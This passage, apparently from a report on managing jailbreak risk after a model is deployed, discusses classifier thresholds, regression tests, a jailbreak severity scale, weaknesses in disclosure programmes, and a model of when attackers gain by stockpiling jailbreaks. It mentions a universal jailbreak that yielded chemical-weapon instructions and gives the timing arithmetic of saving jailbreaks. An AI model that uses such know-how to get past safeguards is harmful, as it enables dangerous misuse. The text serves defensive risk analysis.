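The safeguards tested at launch may not be the ones in place a few months later. Both companies launched with strict settings and said they would refine them to reduce false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers will press for fewer interruptions. A better classifier can reduce them without letting more attacks through, but raising the cut-off in the table from 40 to 60 would let the 25-point jailbreak produce an attack again. Both changes lower the rate of false alarms, so the developer has to repeat the attacks on the whole stack afterwards to find out whether more of them succeed.

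New products can also change the risk. On 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. An agent that works continuously may let an attacker do more with each successful jailbreak, even if jailbreaks are no easier to find, and tests of the chat product alone wouldn't measure that effect.

When someone finds a new attack on a hosted model, the developer can usually fix the model. OpenAI retests known jailbreaks against each new version and has a team on call at all hours. These retests, called regression tests, catch old weaknesses that come back, but by design they don't find new ones. The speed of a fix matters as much as its quality. In the simulation described earlier, the developer had three months before a public jailbreak pushed the yearly risk over its limit. The Fable 5 case took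 less than three weeks, but only because a government order had led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone at once.

Developers also have to choose which reports to deal with first. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools do, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to use, and is easier to obtain. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it, for example if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unfixed weakness. This rule is useful for layered safeguards because two minor weaknesses can combine to let an attack through.

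Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero makes sense for a flaw that most defenders have repaired, but a baseline that moves with competitors' models has the drawback described earlier.

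### Weaknesses that developers never hear about

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and many people who find one have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which researchers can join only if the company accepts them and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

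Keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer fixes it avoids handing it to attackers. But Anthropic's agreement requires secrecy even after the fix, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether participants in either programme may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If they may not, one company could fix a shared flaw while its competitors' models stay vulnerable, which would do little to reduce the world's residual risk.

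Reports of jailbreaks can also get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that companies may fear creating a record that could be used against them in court, but a small or disorganised safety team would also explain the silence. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

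They have a stake in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They nevertheless give Anthropic credit for the channel it opened after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak there without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing, so a finder who wants money might sell the jailbreak instead. It also doesn't cover biology, where the possible harm is at least as great.

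Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and let the finder publish after a limited period. A central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so it would need very good security. But the clearing house could also publish how often people find serious jailbreaks and how long each company takes to fix them, which analysts could use to update a risk estimate after a model is released.

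### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

Some people who find jailbreaks are attackers, who may save them for later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of when waiting benefits the attacker. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to notice and fix it. A saved jailbreak may be lost if someone else discovers it, but it may also work on a later AI model that can do more damage.

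Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and its value to the attacker grows by one unit each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or immediately if that value is negative. The article sets τ at roughly 4.3 months, based on a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The table gives the results for several half-lives.

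| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

An attacker benefits from waiting if the half-life of a privately held jailbreak is longer than about three months. Nobody has measured that half-life. The article cites an estimate of about five years for the median life of secret software flaws, but jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because an operator can change a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once. The model assumes a patient attacker. A criminal who needs money this month, or who expects to be arrested soon, won't wait a year for a better result. The model applies best to well-funded groups, which are also the ones most able to cause a catastrophe.

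If such groups do wait, a developer will see weaker attacks than the ones it should fear. Several groups might also use their saved jailbreaks soon after the same powerful model is released, so a long quiet period could end with many attacks at once.

Even without saved jailbreaks, a lack of observed misuse is informative only if the developer would probably have noticed misuse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some group is using a model to prepare an attack. If monitoring would detect such a group 30% of the time, detecting nothing lowers that chance only to 41%, compared with 9% if monitoring would detect the group 90% of the time. A developer that cites a lack of observed misuse should therefore also report its detection rate, which it can estimate by paying testers to run realistic campaigns without warning the monitoring team.
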